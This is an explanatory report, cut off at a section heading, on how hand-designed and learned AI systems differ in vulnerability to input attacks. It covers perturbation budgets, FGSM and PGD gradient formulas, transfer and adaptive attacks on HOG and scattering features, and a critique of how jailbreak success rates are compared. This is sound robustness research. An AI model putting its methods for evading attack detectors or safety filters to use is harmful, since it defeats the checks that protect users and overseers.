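# Hand-designed, mixed and fully learned AI systems, and how their vulnerability to input attacks differs

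## What is hand-designed and what is learned in an AI system

An artificial intelligence system is software that turns an input, such as a photograph or an email, into a judgement or an action. Engineers can design a part of the system by hand, specifying its behaviour as a rule, a formula or a search procedure. They can also train a part, by choosing an adjustable mathematical function, feeding it many examples and letting an algorithm tune its internal numbers until the outputs fit. Most systems in use are mixed, with parts of both kinds. An attacker may need only a well-chosen input to fool such a system, for example to get a fraudulent email past a filter. How well this works may depend on which parts are hand-designed and which are learned.

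Waymo's driverless taxis use a mixed system, which the company describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A trained network, the sensor fusion encoder, takes in signals from the car's cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). It describes the street in two forms, as a human-readable list of objects, their attributes and the road layout, and as embeddings, which are long rows of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. Another trained network, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini model, uses camera images to add information about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. A decoder uses both networks' outputs to predict where other road users will go and to generate a trajectory for the car. A separate validation layer then tests that trajectory.

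People decided that the readable list should contain things like objects and lanes, and the network learned in training how to find them in the sensor data. The validation layer is harder to classify because Waymo does not specify which of its checks are fixed rules. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as a hard backstop that compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, which suggests hand-written code. Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, among its techniques.

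openpilot, an open-source driving assistant that also relies on a large neural network, has a check with no such ambiguity. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, its developers describe a small device between the assistant and the car that keeps a variable named "controls_allowed". Control messages reach the car only while the variable permits them. The driver grants permission by turning on cruise control and withdraws it by cancelling cruise control or touching the brake. No image in front of the camera can change this, because the rule never consults the camera. For the same reason the rule cannot tell a sensible turn of the wheel from a turn towards a wall.

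### Features, decisions and checks

A system's features are the measurements it bases its decision on. An engineered feature is one that people chose and defined. For example, one early medical program recommended for or against caesarean delivery based on a handful of facts that a doctor gave it, such as whether the womb had a scar. Training supplied only the weight of each fact.

This approach is hard to apply to photographs. A car's wheel is round, but shadows, glare and the fender break up the circle, so it is hard to write down what a wheel looks like in pixels. Engineers therefore let training find the description too. The result is a learned representation, an internal description of the input whose form comes from data. In a passage quoted in the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explain that each layer of a network computes a new representation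 from the one before it, and that the backpropagation algorithm indicates how the layers' parameters should change.

In an end-to-end system, one trained model maps raw input to output, such as camera pixels to steering commands in a car. Waymo argues against this design because people cannot easily see how such a model reaches a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, warns that competitors who rely on single end-to-end systems are taking on risk. Waymo has a commercial stake in the argument, and the reporter notes that the answer could decide whether it keeps its head start or newer rivals reach the road faster. A system trained end to end may still be a mixed system. Waymo trains its own main model end to end, in the sense that error signals pass back through all of it, but keeps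 the readable list and the separate check.

A guard rail is a check around a model that can block or change its input, its output or its actions. openpilot's device is a deterministic guard rail because it applies fixed rules and contains no learned model. A learned guard rail is a trained model, and Waymo's validation layer seems to be at least partly learned.

A single position on a spectrum from hand-designed to learned cannot fully describe an AI system, because its features can become more learned while the checks on it grow, as Waymo's development shows. The industry once used separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo has since consolidated such work into fewer, larger models, so that what is relevant is learned from data rather than set by "brittle human priors". It has also added the independent validation layer.

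It works better to ask separately who specified the features, the decision, and the checks around it. The table gives typical answers for six systems, though individual products vary.

| System | Who specified the features? | Who specified the decision? | Who specified the checks around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written spam rule | People: certain words, certain sender addresses | People: block the message if the words appear | People, where checks exist: a list of senders whose mail always passes |
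| Edge-histogram image classifier | People: counts of edges in each direction | Training: weights that fit a set of labelled pictures | Usually nobody |
| Perceptual hash (a short code that should stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly) | People in some hashes, training in others | People: two pictures match if their codes differ in few enough places | People: for instance, a human reviewer looks at each match |
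| LiDAR obstacle detector | Both: people sort the laser points into a grid, and a network builds its own description from there | Both: a network scores parts of the scene, and written steps group them into obstacles | Depends on the vehicle: fixed limits, a trained validator or both |
| Go program | Mostly training, on board positions that people encoded | Both: a written search procedure compares moves by a network's estimates | People: the rules of the game exclude illegal moves |
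| Language-model agent with a permission check | Training | Training: the model proposes the next action | People: a fixed list of actions that the agent may take or must ask about |

A written spam rule and a language-model agent differ in their features and decisions, but people wrote the checks around both. The edge-histogram classifier combines engineered features with a learned decision, while the Go program does nearly the reverse, using learned judgements in a written search. Which of the two is more hand-designed depends on which column matters. The perceptual hash is the most useful row for studying vulnerability, because engineers can replace its engineered code with a learned one without changing the matching rule.

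### Attacks through the input

In an input attack, someone chooses an input to make a deployed system err, without altering the system or its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such attacks "evasion" when they target systems that classify or predict. For language models, it distinguishes direct prompting, in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. This report counts all of these as input attacks. The guide traces attacks on simple linear spam filters to 2004, almost a decade before the work that made the problem famous for image networks.

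Data poisoning happens earlier than an input attack, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the finished system. Backdoor attacks do not count as input attacks, because they also require tampering with the training data.

Ordinary software exploits also often arrive as input. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) compares the defences against exploits and input attacks. A programmer can strip dangerous characters from the form's input, or reject an input too long for the memory set aside for it. A driving system should likewise ignore a printed or projected picture of a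 stop sign, but for many such cases nobody has a simple rule that separates valid inputs from invalid ones. An exploit makes software do what its programmers never permitted, while in an input attack every component may run exactly as built and the system still gives a wrong answer. By that test, an attack on the code that shrinks a picture before a network processes it is also an input attack, even though that code is hand-designed.

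How much may the attacker change? The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed under a stated measure. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual formula. Let x be the original input, f the model, y the desired output and A(x) the attacker's version of the input. The attacker wins if

f(A(x)) ≠ y while ‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

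Here ε is the budget and p selects the measure. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any one pixel. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers also write p = 0 for the number of pixels changed. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a change of 2 levels to every pixel and a change of 200 levels to one pixel both have size 200 under p = 2. Under p = ∞ their sizes are 2 and 200, and under p = 0 they are 10,000 and 1. If a defender reports safety under only one measure, readers may therefore learn very little about safety under another.

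Outside the laboratory, this formula often describes the wrong attacker. Evtimov and colleagues point out that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to individual pixels, because the model receives its images from a camera, and that they do not have to keep their changes small. They can project a whole false road sign. Security filters involve a different constraint. As Vassilev and colleagues note, an altered program file or stream of network traffic must remain feasible, and methods developed for images tend to produce files that are not. A budget there might allow any change after which the malicious program still runs.

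A description of an attack should also state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals and can calculate which small changes to the input push the output furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the system's outputs. An attacker who can see them can submit many variants of an input and compare the resulting scores or labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. White-box attacks are sometimes about ten times as efficient, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), but attackers of real systems rarely have the necessary knowledge.

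An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can use a transfer attack. The attacker builds or borrows a substitute model, works out a white-box attack against it, and uses the resulting input on the real target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting hostile inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences.

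*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Its "black-box" attacks still assume that the attacker knows the feature set, which matters a good deal for mixed systems. An image network's features are just pixels, so knowing them helps the attacker little. But a malware detector's engineered features may be secret, and an attacker who knows them already knows much of the hand-designed part of the system.

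### The claim under test

The central claim is that a system near the hand-designed end is still exposed to input attacks when its decisions rest on learned features. If h is the learned part and g is the hand-written rule that uses its output, the system computes g(h(x)). Suppose an attacker can alter x, within the budget, until h gives the same output as it would for a quite different input z. The system then computes g(h(z)), so it treats the altered x as if it were z, even if the rule is flawless.

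Under this argument, the hand-written rule g can still limit what an attack achieves, even where it cannot prevent the error. It can permit only harmless outputs, whatever the value of h, or it can also use an input the attacker does not control, such as a brake pedal. However, the argument would hold equally well if h were an engineered measurement that an attacker could steer. If engineered features prove just as easy to manipulate, then learning is not the cause of the vulnerability.

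Evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Evtimov and colleagues, then at Microsoft and the University of Washington, attacked machine-learning products with millions of users and had full access to their internals. When one model let an invalid input through, the models after it received data they could not handle, and a hostile input could then compromise the entire system. This fits the claim, but the vulnerabilities often came from the programmed logic that combined the models' outputs, so the hand-designed part was also partly responsible. The team also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly, so a system that stops answering after several bad inputs would have made the attacks harder.

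Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies should leave the model as it is and change the system around it. Training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They calculate that, if an error under attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the resistant model is worth using only when the loss of accuracy is smaller than A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate, with one attack in every hundred inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. This small limit depends heavily on the assumption of equal harm. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm, the limit rises to about 48 points. Raff and colleagues concede that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. Their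 case for leaving the model alone is therefore much stronger for a film recommender than for a bank.

Most of the evidence on the claim consists of attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal within the budget. These rates are mostly hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two methods for making a language model comply with harmful requests, in which one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The scores measured different things, because the higher-scoring method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other drew only one response. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on one try has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

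The judge that decides what counts as success can also distort the figures. In a constructed example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases for each. The measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on the first system and misses on the second.

Differences in attack budget and attacker knowledge cause the same difficulty. One team might attack an edge-histogram classifier without knowing how it works, changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, and succeed 10 per cent of the time. Another might attack a neural network with full knowledge of it, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels, and succeed 95 per cent of the time. The gap could come from the classifiers, the larger budget or the extra knowledge, and the two percentages are not enough to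 tell which.

Comparisons between two systems deserve the most weight when one team attacks both under the same budget, with the same knowledge and number of tries, and adapts its method to each. A system that holds up better against a strong attacker than its rival does against a weak one is not necessarily more robust. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* treats white-box tests as giving an upper bound on the damage, but the bound is only as good as the attack. A low attack success rate may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough, as happened with those thirteen broken defences.

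## Whether hand-designed image features resist small changes

An edge-histogram classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred measurements of edge direction, so changing each pixel by one or two brightness levels could plausibly have little effect on those measurements. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* and concluded that engineered features give no inherent protection. Their results support a narrower conclusion. Explaining why takes some mathematics, because the outcome depends on both how far a small change in the pixels can move the features and how far the features can then move the decision.

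### Why small changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose its inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 grey picture, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the usual 255 brightness levels, can lower the score by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the rest. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is put in the wrong class.

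*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. An attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The total movement grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because most of the changes cancel. If the attacker in the example chose the direction of each pixel's change by coin toss, the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as far.

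This arithmetic is the same whether an engineer writes down 10,000 weights by hand or lets training set them. It also applies to shallow models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On all ten digits, a shallow classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered images wrong and a deeper network got 89.4 per cent wrong.

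They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly, but this is more doubtful. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at bends, and the linear explanation requires a picture and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. So the sum above is exact for a linear classifier but only roughly right for a deep network.

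### Two gradient attacks

With a deep network, an attacker cannot simply read off which way to push each pixel, but can calculate it. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's output f(x) is when the true label is y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow's team introduced, uses only the sign of each rate and takes one step:

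x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget ε. For a two-class linear classifier, no other change within the budget does more damage. For a deep network the gradient becomes out of date as soon as the picture moves, so attackers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

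x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. If ε is 4 brightness levels and α is 2, a pixel already 4 levels above its original value stays there when the next step would add 2 more. Hsain and colleagues ran both attacks on VGG16, a standard image network. Its accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 18 per cent under FGSM and about 1 per cent under PGD.

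The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same gradients. The developer generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow's team used this method to cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

### Predictive but fragile features

Many small changes can add up to overturn a decision, but this does not explain why training puts so much weight on patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns do predict the label. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a visible ear over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

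Their definitions apply to any feature f, meaning any function that turns an input into a number, such as a hand-written edge count or a value computed inside a network. Each feature is scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The label y is +1 or −1, and E is the average over the data.

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each input: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
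- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and no γ of zero or more satisfies the second. An attacker can then turn the correlation around, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Their model of two classes with bell-curve measurements shows how a good classifier comes to rely on fragile features. When the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a variance of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. Their weights are 1 and 40, because the second measurement varies so little that it separates the classes better. A typical member of the first class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, the score falls to −3. The same change to the first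 measurement lowers the score by only 0.2. The classifier would rely on the fragile measurement even if both were edge counts that an engineer defined.

Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each picture, say a dog, they picked another class at random, say "cat", changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

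The fragile patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that traces of robust features in the alterations may account for a small part of the 63.3 per cent, and that some attacks do not use fragile features. But their account explains why transfer attacks work. If the fragile patterns are properties of the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones, so an attack on one model will also work on others.

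Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that usefulness for one kind of training is a weak test of a feature. They built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only fragile features and used it to train models in four ways. One method was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the model filled in hidden patches of a picture, matched two altered copies of the same picture, or removed noise. The team added a simple classifier to each model trained without labels, then compared each model's accuracy with that of one trained the same way on natural images. Fragile features gave 91 per cent of the natural accuracy with labels, but only 31, 43 and 51 per cent with the other three methods. Robust features gave between 79 and 90 per cent throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to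 a particular way of learning. They also found that attacks barely transferred between models trained in different ways.

This objection offers little reassurance about ordinary image classifiers, because they learn from labels and the shortcuts work in that kind of learning. It matters more for hand-designed features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attack on a neural network should also fool an edge-based classifier when the edge measurements preserve the same fragile patterns. If the patterns are instead shortcuts specific to one way of learning, the attack may be much less effective against a system that uses a different description of the image. Neither team tested hand-designed features.

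### A classifier on top of fixed features

In a typical mixed image classifier, engineers fix the features φ and training produces a classifier g that uses them. A bound on how far an attack can move the output of such a system follows from how steep each part is. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If φ has the constant L_φ, a change δ to the picture moves the features by at most L_φ · ‖δ‖. If g has the constant L_g, the output moves by at most L_g times as far as the features did. Together,

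|g(φ(x + δ)) − g(φ(x))| ≤ L_g · L_φ · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, its size under p = 2. The engineer's choice of features settles only L_φ. Training settles L_g, and ordinary training has no reason to keep it small.

In the example with 10,000 pixels, the classifier worked directly on the picture, so L_φ was 1. L_g was the length of the weight vector, 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The attacker's change also had a length of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The bound on the change in score is therefore 1.0, and the score moved by exactly that much.

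Even features with L_φ = 1, which never enlarge a change, do not guarantee safety. In a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, changing every pixel by 4/255 produces a change of length 4/255 × √4,096, or about 1.0. If L_g is also 1 and the picture's score is 0.8, the bound rules out errors only for changes shorter than 0.8, so it does not cover this one. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change per pixel has a length of about 6.1. To rule out errors at that size, the features would have to shrink changes considerably, or the classifier would have to leave wide margins. An attack of length 1.0 may still fail, since the decision boundary may lie in another direction or further away than in the worst case.

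Features designed to be robust can do better than L_φ = 1, at least on well-separated data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a feature computed from a graph of the whole dataset. The graph links any two examples within a chosen distance, and the feature gives each example a value that varies as little as possible across the links. Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart, and the graph links points up to 6ε apart. An attacker who moves every point by ε can change the distance between two points by at most 2ε, so the links and the feature do not change.

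Photographs seldom form such clean clusters, and a robust feature need not help predict the label. Garg and colleagues also note that robust features can be expected to give a robust model only if the classifier that uses them is "reasonably Lipschitz". They tested their features only against transfer attacks and acknowledge that stronger attacks might do more damage.

### How a histogram of oriented gradients is computed

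The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is a widely used image feature that engineers designed to record the shapes of objects through the directions of their edges. One simple version, applied to a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, works as follows.

1. For each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. If the differences are 30 and 40, the brightness gradient has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and an angle of about 53 degrees.
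2. Divide the picture into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 64 cells.
3. Give each cell six bins, one for every 30 degrees between 0 and 180. Each pixel adds its gradient strength to the bin for its angle, so the pixel above adds 50 to the second bin.
4. Group neighbouring cells into blocks and divide the values in each block by their overall length. This makes the description similar in bright and dim light.
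5. Join all the values into one list. With one cell per block, the list has 64 × 6 = 384 numbers. With overlapping blocks of three by three cells, it has 1,944.

A classifier then learns to tell objects apart from these lists.

Averaging over a cell suppresses some noise, but two of these steps can enlarge small changes. In the version above, a gradient at 29.9 degrees goes into the first bin and one at 30.1 degrees into the second, so a tiny change to a pixel can move a gradient's whole contribution from one bin to the other. A function with such jumps has no finite L_φ. Some implementations avoid the jumps by sharing each contribution between neighbouring bins.

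The division in step 4 can matter more. Suppose a cell shows an evenly grey patch of sky, and an attacker adds vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker than the original. The left and right neighbours of every pixel now differ by 8, so the 64 pixels add 512 to the first bin and nothing to the others. If the block contains only this cell, the division turns 512 into 1. Bold stripes of 100 levels would give the same six numbers, so the classifier can't use these numbers to distinguish them from faint stripes that a person might overlook.

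The stripes have less effect in a larger block. If a neighbouring cell contains a sharp vertical edge of 200 levels, that edge contributes 3,200, and the value for the faint stripes falls from 1 to about 0.16. This suggests that larger blocks should make HOG harder to fool, except where a block covers only sky.

### Testing HOG with attacks on a neural network

Hsain and colleagues tested a transfer attack with VGG16 as the surrogate, or substitute, model. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and altered them with FGSM and PGD to fool VGG16, using no information about HOG. They then computed HOG features from the altered pictures and tested four conventional classifiers and a small neural network, all trained on HOG features from unaltered pictures, in each of eight configurations. Seven configurations used various combinations of cell size, block size and number of bins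 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the eighth repeated one of these at 8/255.

At 4/255, FGSM reduced accuracy by 16.6 to 59.1 per cent of its original value. In the best configuration, with blocks of three by three cells, a kernel support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a curved boundary, lost 30.7 per cent of its accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the three most similar training pictures, lost 16.6 per cent. AlexNet, a neural network that works directly on pixels, lost 14.4 per cent under the same attacks. The team infers that adversarial vulnerability is a "fundamental property of image classification systems".

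Accuracy under attack was higher with larger blocks. The kernel SVM's accuracy on FGSM images rose from 31.0 per cent with one-cell blocks to 59.8 per cent with the largest. Hsain and colleagues attribute this to smoothing over a wider area, and the shared division in step 4 would have a similar effect.

The accuracies are seriously flawed because the team trained the final classifiers on the full set of unaltered pictures and applied the attacks to those same pictures. The "clean" scores therefore appear to measure how well each classifier memorized its training pictures. Most of the scores were far lower in cross-validation, where a classifier is trained on four fifths of the pictures and tested on the remaining fifth. The table gives the results for the one configuration that the team cross-validated.

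| Classifier on HOG features | Unaltered pictures, cross-validated | Unaltered pictures, reported "clean" score | Same pictures after FGSM at 4/255 | Reported relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 44% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 41% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 35% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 58% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on attacked versions of its training pictures than on clean pictures it had never seen. When it classifies an unaltered training picture, one of the three nearest neighbours is the picture itself, which supplies a correct vote. A small change can move the picture far enough from its stored copy to lose that vote, so accuracy can drop even if the classifier would do no worse on unseen attacked pictures than on unseen clean ones. Much of the kernel SVM's 58 per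 cent drop may have the same cause. Nobody measured how these classifiers do on unseen pictures under attack, so the true effect could also be large.

The linear SVM gives the most credible result. It scored almost the same on training and test pictures, so memorisation explains little of its fall from 42.0 to 27.4 per cent. The attack was not designed with HOG in mind, so this fall is enough to reject the idea that edge histograms filter out such attacks completely. The comparison with AlexNet is much weaker evidence because it relies on a single target network, whose starting score of 90 per cent was its accuracy on training pictures (it scored 84 per cent on test pictures).

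The study has other limits, some of which Hsain and colleagues list. They used one dataset and one surrogate, and they did not repeat any runs, so their results have no error bars. The small neural network's scores give some idea of how large those error bars might be. It scored 48.5 per cent on clean pictures in one configuration and 42.0 per cent in another that differed only in the strength of the attack. The clean features were the same both times, so the 6.5-point difference must come from the training run or from a mistake.

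To show that the changes were hard to see, the team also calculated the cosine similarity between original and attacked pictures at a budget of 8/255. They report an average of about 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This is hard to reconcile with the stated budget, because a picture of medium brightness should stay above 0.99 after such a small change. They may have calculated the similarity on rescaled data, but if the pictures did change that much, the attacks were stronger than the paper states.

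The team also emphasizes that FGSM did more damage than PGD to every HOG classifier in every configuration, although PGD was far stronger against VGG16. They suggest that PGD exploits details of VGG16 that HOG discards. But FGSM also did more damage than PGD to AlexNet, so the reversal is not unique to hand-designed features. Part of the reason may be that FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, while PGD's successive steps can partly cancel.

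An attacker who knew that the target used HOG could do better by replacing the jumps between bins with a smooth approximation and running PGD through the whole pipeline, or by looking for faint textures in flat regions, as in the striped sky. Hsain and colleagues did not try such an adaptive attack. They cite Mohammed and colleagues, who attacked HOG classifiers for orthopaedic images directly and found them substantially vulnerable. The drops in the transfer study are therefore weak evidence of the worst that an attacker could do.

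### Wavelet scattering

Another hand-designed description, wavelet scattering, has given more encouraging results. A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular width and direction. The scattering transform slides wavelets of many widths and directions across the picture and records how strongly each one matches at each position, ignoring the sign or phase of the match. It can apply wavelets again to these strengths to capture how they vary, and it then averages the results over a neighbourhood. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) describes the transform as a cascade of wavelet transforms and modulus functions, where the modulus keeps only the strength of each match.

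Like HOG, scattering measures edges in different directions and pools them locally. But it has no hard bins and does not need to divide by local contrast, so faint stripes stay faint. With suitable scaling, its Lipschitz constant is 1.

*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) includes a small test of whether that is enough. The researchers put a linear classifier on scattering features, trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and attacked it using the sign of the gradient. The attack changed the system's label for one picture from tiger cat, which was correct, to magnetic compass. They concluded that a constant of 1 "is not sufficient to be visually robust" with a linear classifier on top. They illustrate only one picture and give no success rate, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. The classifier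 was also weak, with 17.4 per cent accuracy before the attack.

In other ImageNet experiments in the same paper, the researchers divided each scattering value by its typical spread before passing it to the learned part. This standardisation is common and usually helps training, but it also enlarges the values that vary least, as in the example where one measurement got a weight of 40. That can undo some of the stability that the transform provides.

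Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025), in *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features* (IEEE Access), report that scattering features are more resilient to attacks than a deep network's features. Their Adversarial Awareness Score compares how robust the two sets of features are for a given input, and a large disparity suggests an attack. On ImageNet, the method distinguished attacked from ordinary pictures with an average accuracy of 87.28 per cent across several types of attack. The researchers also used the score during training to penalise the network for being too sensitive to inputs that looked like attacks.

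The abstract mentions "multiple attack types" but no attacker who knew about the score and tried to keep it low, so there are no grounds for treating the 87.28 per cent as resistance to adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker would add a second term to the loss, to find a change that fools the network while keeping the two sets of features in agreement. Scattering would not prevent this, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. The 2018 paper used such gradients for a harmless purpose, adjusting a noise image until its scattering values matched those of a photograph. With averaging over wide neighbourhoods, the resulting pictures differed visibly from the original yet had almost identical scattering values. Such collisions would matter even more for a perceptual hash.

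An accuracy of 87 per cent would be too low for many uses even without adaptive attacks. Suppose the detector makes errors at the same rate on attacked and ordinary pictures, and that one picture in a thousand is an attack. Among 100,000 pictures, it would catch about 87 of the 100 attacks and raise about 12,700 false alarms.

The HOG study and the IEEE Access study measured different things, so their apparently conflicting results can both be true. Hsain and colleagues measured whether classifiers lose accuracy, while Xue and colleagues compared the stability of two sets of features. Scattering features could shift less than a network's features and still change a classifier's decision. Together, the studies suggest that attacks designed for neural networks also disturb engineered features, by an amount that depends on the features, and that this disturbance can differ enough from the one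 inside the network to help detect attacks. Neither study shows what happens when an attacker targets the engineered features themselves.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put a small trained network on top of a fixed scattering transform and tested it on CIFAR-10. They attacked the whole system with full knowledge of it, allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255, using PGD and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They also tested a version with random noise added to the features. For comparison, they tested an ordinary network after adversarial training and a design by Dapello and colleagues that uses hand-tuned filters and noise modelled on the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

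| System | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering, light noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering, stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Monkey-inspired filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Monkey-inspired filters and noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Network with adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

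The first row is the clearest evidence. The features came entirely from a formula, with a Lipschitz constant that engineers would regard as ideal, yet the attacker still reduced accuracy to almost zero. An ordinary undefended network also scores zero in this test. This result is expected from the bound, because the trained network on top of the features had no limit on its steepness. It also supports the report's central claim about systems in which engineers design the features and training supplies the decision.

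The rows with noise are harder to interpret because AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, reduced accuracy less than PGD did, which suggests that the randomness interfered with AutoAttack. An attacker would use whichever method works better, so the lower figure in each row is the safer estimate of robustness. Scattering with the stronger noise keeps 24.8 per cent accuracy under attack, close to the 26.2 per cent of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Noise alone does not explain this result, because Su and Kempe added the same simple kind of noise to the monkey-inspired filters and PGD still reduced their accuracy to almost zero. The choice of engineered features therefore seems to matter once something else weakens the attack.

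Dapello and colleagues had reported that their monkey-inspired design was about as robust as adversarially trained models. Su and Kempe attribute the difference between that result and their own to the size of the changes tested. The earlier tests changed each pixel by at most half a brightness level, one sixteenth of the usual limit.

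## Matching images with hand-designed and learned hashes

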